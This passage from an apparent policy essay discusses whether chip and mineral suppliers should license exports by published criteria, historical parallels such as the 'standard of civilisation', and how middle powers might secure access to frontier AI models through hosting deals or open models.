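Suppliers value discretion because they can bargain with it. If the United States had bound itself in 2025 to license chips only by published criteria, it could not have allowed H20 chip sales in exchange for Chinese magnets. A government that gives up this freedom while its rival keeps it is at a disadvantage.

But American manufacturers suffer from China's discretion just as Chinese AI companies suffer from America's. China has paused the wider rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025, but only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had suspended measures aimed at the United States without dismantling its system of controls. A carmaker in Michigan can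 therefore plan its supplies only a few weeks ahead. If the United States adopted criteria for chips and China adopted them for minerals, each would have a more secure supply of what it buys from the other.

Neither the United States nor China will bind itself first, and each probably believes that its own leverage will grow. Smaller suppliers may gain from binding themselves even if others don't. Washington presses the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling lithography machines to China, and Beijing presses it to allow the sales. If Dutch law listed the permitted grounds for refusal, a minister could tell both governments that the decision was not his to make. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators can gain strength by making themselves unable to concede. A large enough ally could still press the Dutch to change the law, but that would take longer and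 happen in public.

Companies also object that a private business may choose its customers. Leicht adds that selling one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but answering another customer's questions with the newest model takes scarce chips. A country's appeal as a market therefore counts for less than it did with ordinary software. Developers also have reason to be selective because rivals can use a model's answers to train cheaper ones.

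An objective-criteria rule could let a developer leave Valdune out as long as it published its reason, and it could exempt small companies that have no staff to assess 190 countries. Developers might then choose criteria that suit them, and the simplest would be to sell computing time to the highest bidder. An auction is measurable and open to everyone, and it would probably pass the test if the stated purpose were to earn as much as possible, but Merrow's hospitals would still get nothing. Binding companies to objective criteria would help countries that can pay and are refused, but the poorest would still need subsidies.

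### Whether criteria only disguise preferences

Some sceptics think that criteria merely express the preferences of whoever writes them. In the nineteenth century, European governments insisted on trying their citizens in their own courts in Japan, Siam, China and the Ottoman Empire. They said these countries did not meet the "standard of civilisation", which required codified laws, independent judges and protection for foreigners' property. Any state could qualify in principle, but the Europeans had based the standard largely on their own institutions.

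A sceptic can make a similar argument about chips. BIS considers how effective a country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with American officials. Malaysia trades heavily with China and does not regard it as an enemy, so BIS is partly measuring whether Malaysia will help carry out American policy towards China. A neutral country with honest customs officers and excellent records could still score badly.

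A supplier can only partly meet this objection. It could count missing chips wherever they ended up, and give countries no credit for generally supporting its foreign policy. But the supplier would still choose the purpose of the controls, and a country that disagreed with that purpose would have to comply or do without the chips.

Japan's experience shows why a self-serving standard can still be better than none. Japan wrote new legal codes on French and German models and pointed out that it now met the Europeans' conditions, and the foreign courts closed in 1899. Its growing navy probably helped. Britain and the United States did not give up their courts in China, which was weaker, until 1943.

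One can also measure how far governments depart from the reasons they give. Donors say they allocate much of their aid by need. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that when a country took one of the temporary seats on the UN Security Council, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%. A seat does not make a country poorer, so the extra money was presumably for its vote. The smaller rise in UN aid may mean that shared rules restrain favouritism, but the two kinds of aid differ in other ways, and much of the UN increase came through UNICEF, where American influence was strong.

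Researchers could do the same with chips. If BIS published its scores, anyone could check whether the scores predicted a country's treatment better than that country's investments in the United States did. Without the scores, neither the sceptics nor BIS can prove their point.

### Building capacity instead of asking for fair terms

Other writers advise countries to spend less effort on arguing for fair treatment and more on reducing their dependence on it. Leicht expects the best new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, mostly American, and only months later to everyone else. He doubts that middle powers can solve this by building their own frontier models now, though he wants them to keep some ability to do so.

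His main proposal is that an American ally offer cheap electricity to an American company's data centre in exchange for a contract guaranteeing the ally access to the company's newest models. If the company broke the contract, the host could cut off the power and leave it with an idle building. If the American government ordered the company to break the contract, it would face angry lobbyists from its own technology industry.

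The June order casts some doubt on the last step, since Washington kept foreigners off Fable 5 for over two weeks despite the industry's support for Anthropic. The plan also works only for countries with energy to spare, so Norway could make such an offer but Merrow could not. Hosting is also dangerous. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations, and that banks and transport systems failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

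Stauffacher's advice is cheaper to follow. He suggests that countries adapt open models to their own languages, laws and health services, and share regional computing centres. He cites Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities released with its weights, data and training methods. Nobody can withdraw a model that a ministry has downloaded, so open models give countries real protection against being cut off.

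Countries that build their own models or use open ones still depend on suppliers. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and the January 2025 rule would have capped Switzerland's chip imports. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, and Shivam warns that Indian businesses relying on DeepSeek and Alibaba can't be sure of getting future versions if Beijing adopts its draft controls. A country that wants to build its own capacity still has to buy chips, and the terms of sale matter most at the start, when it has no alternative.
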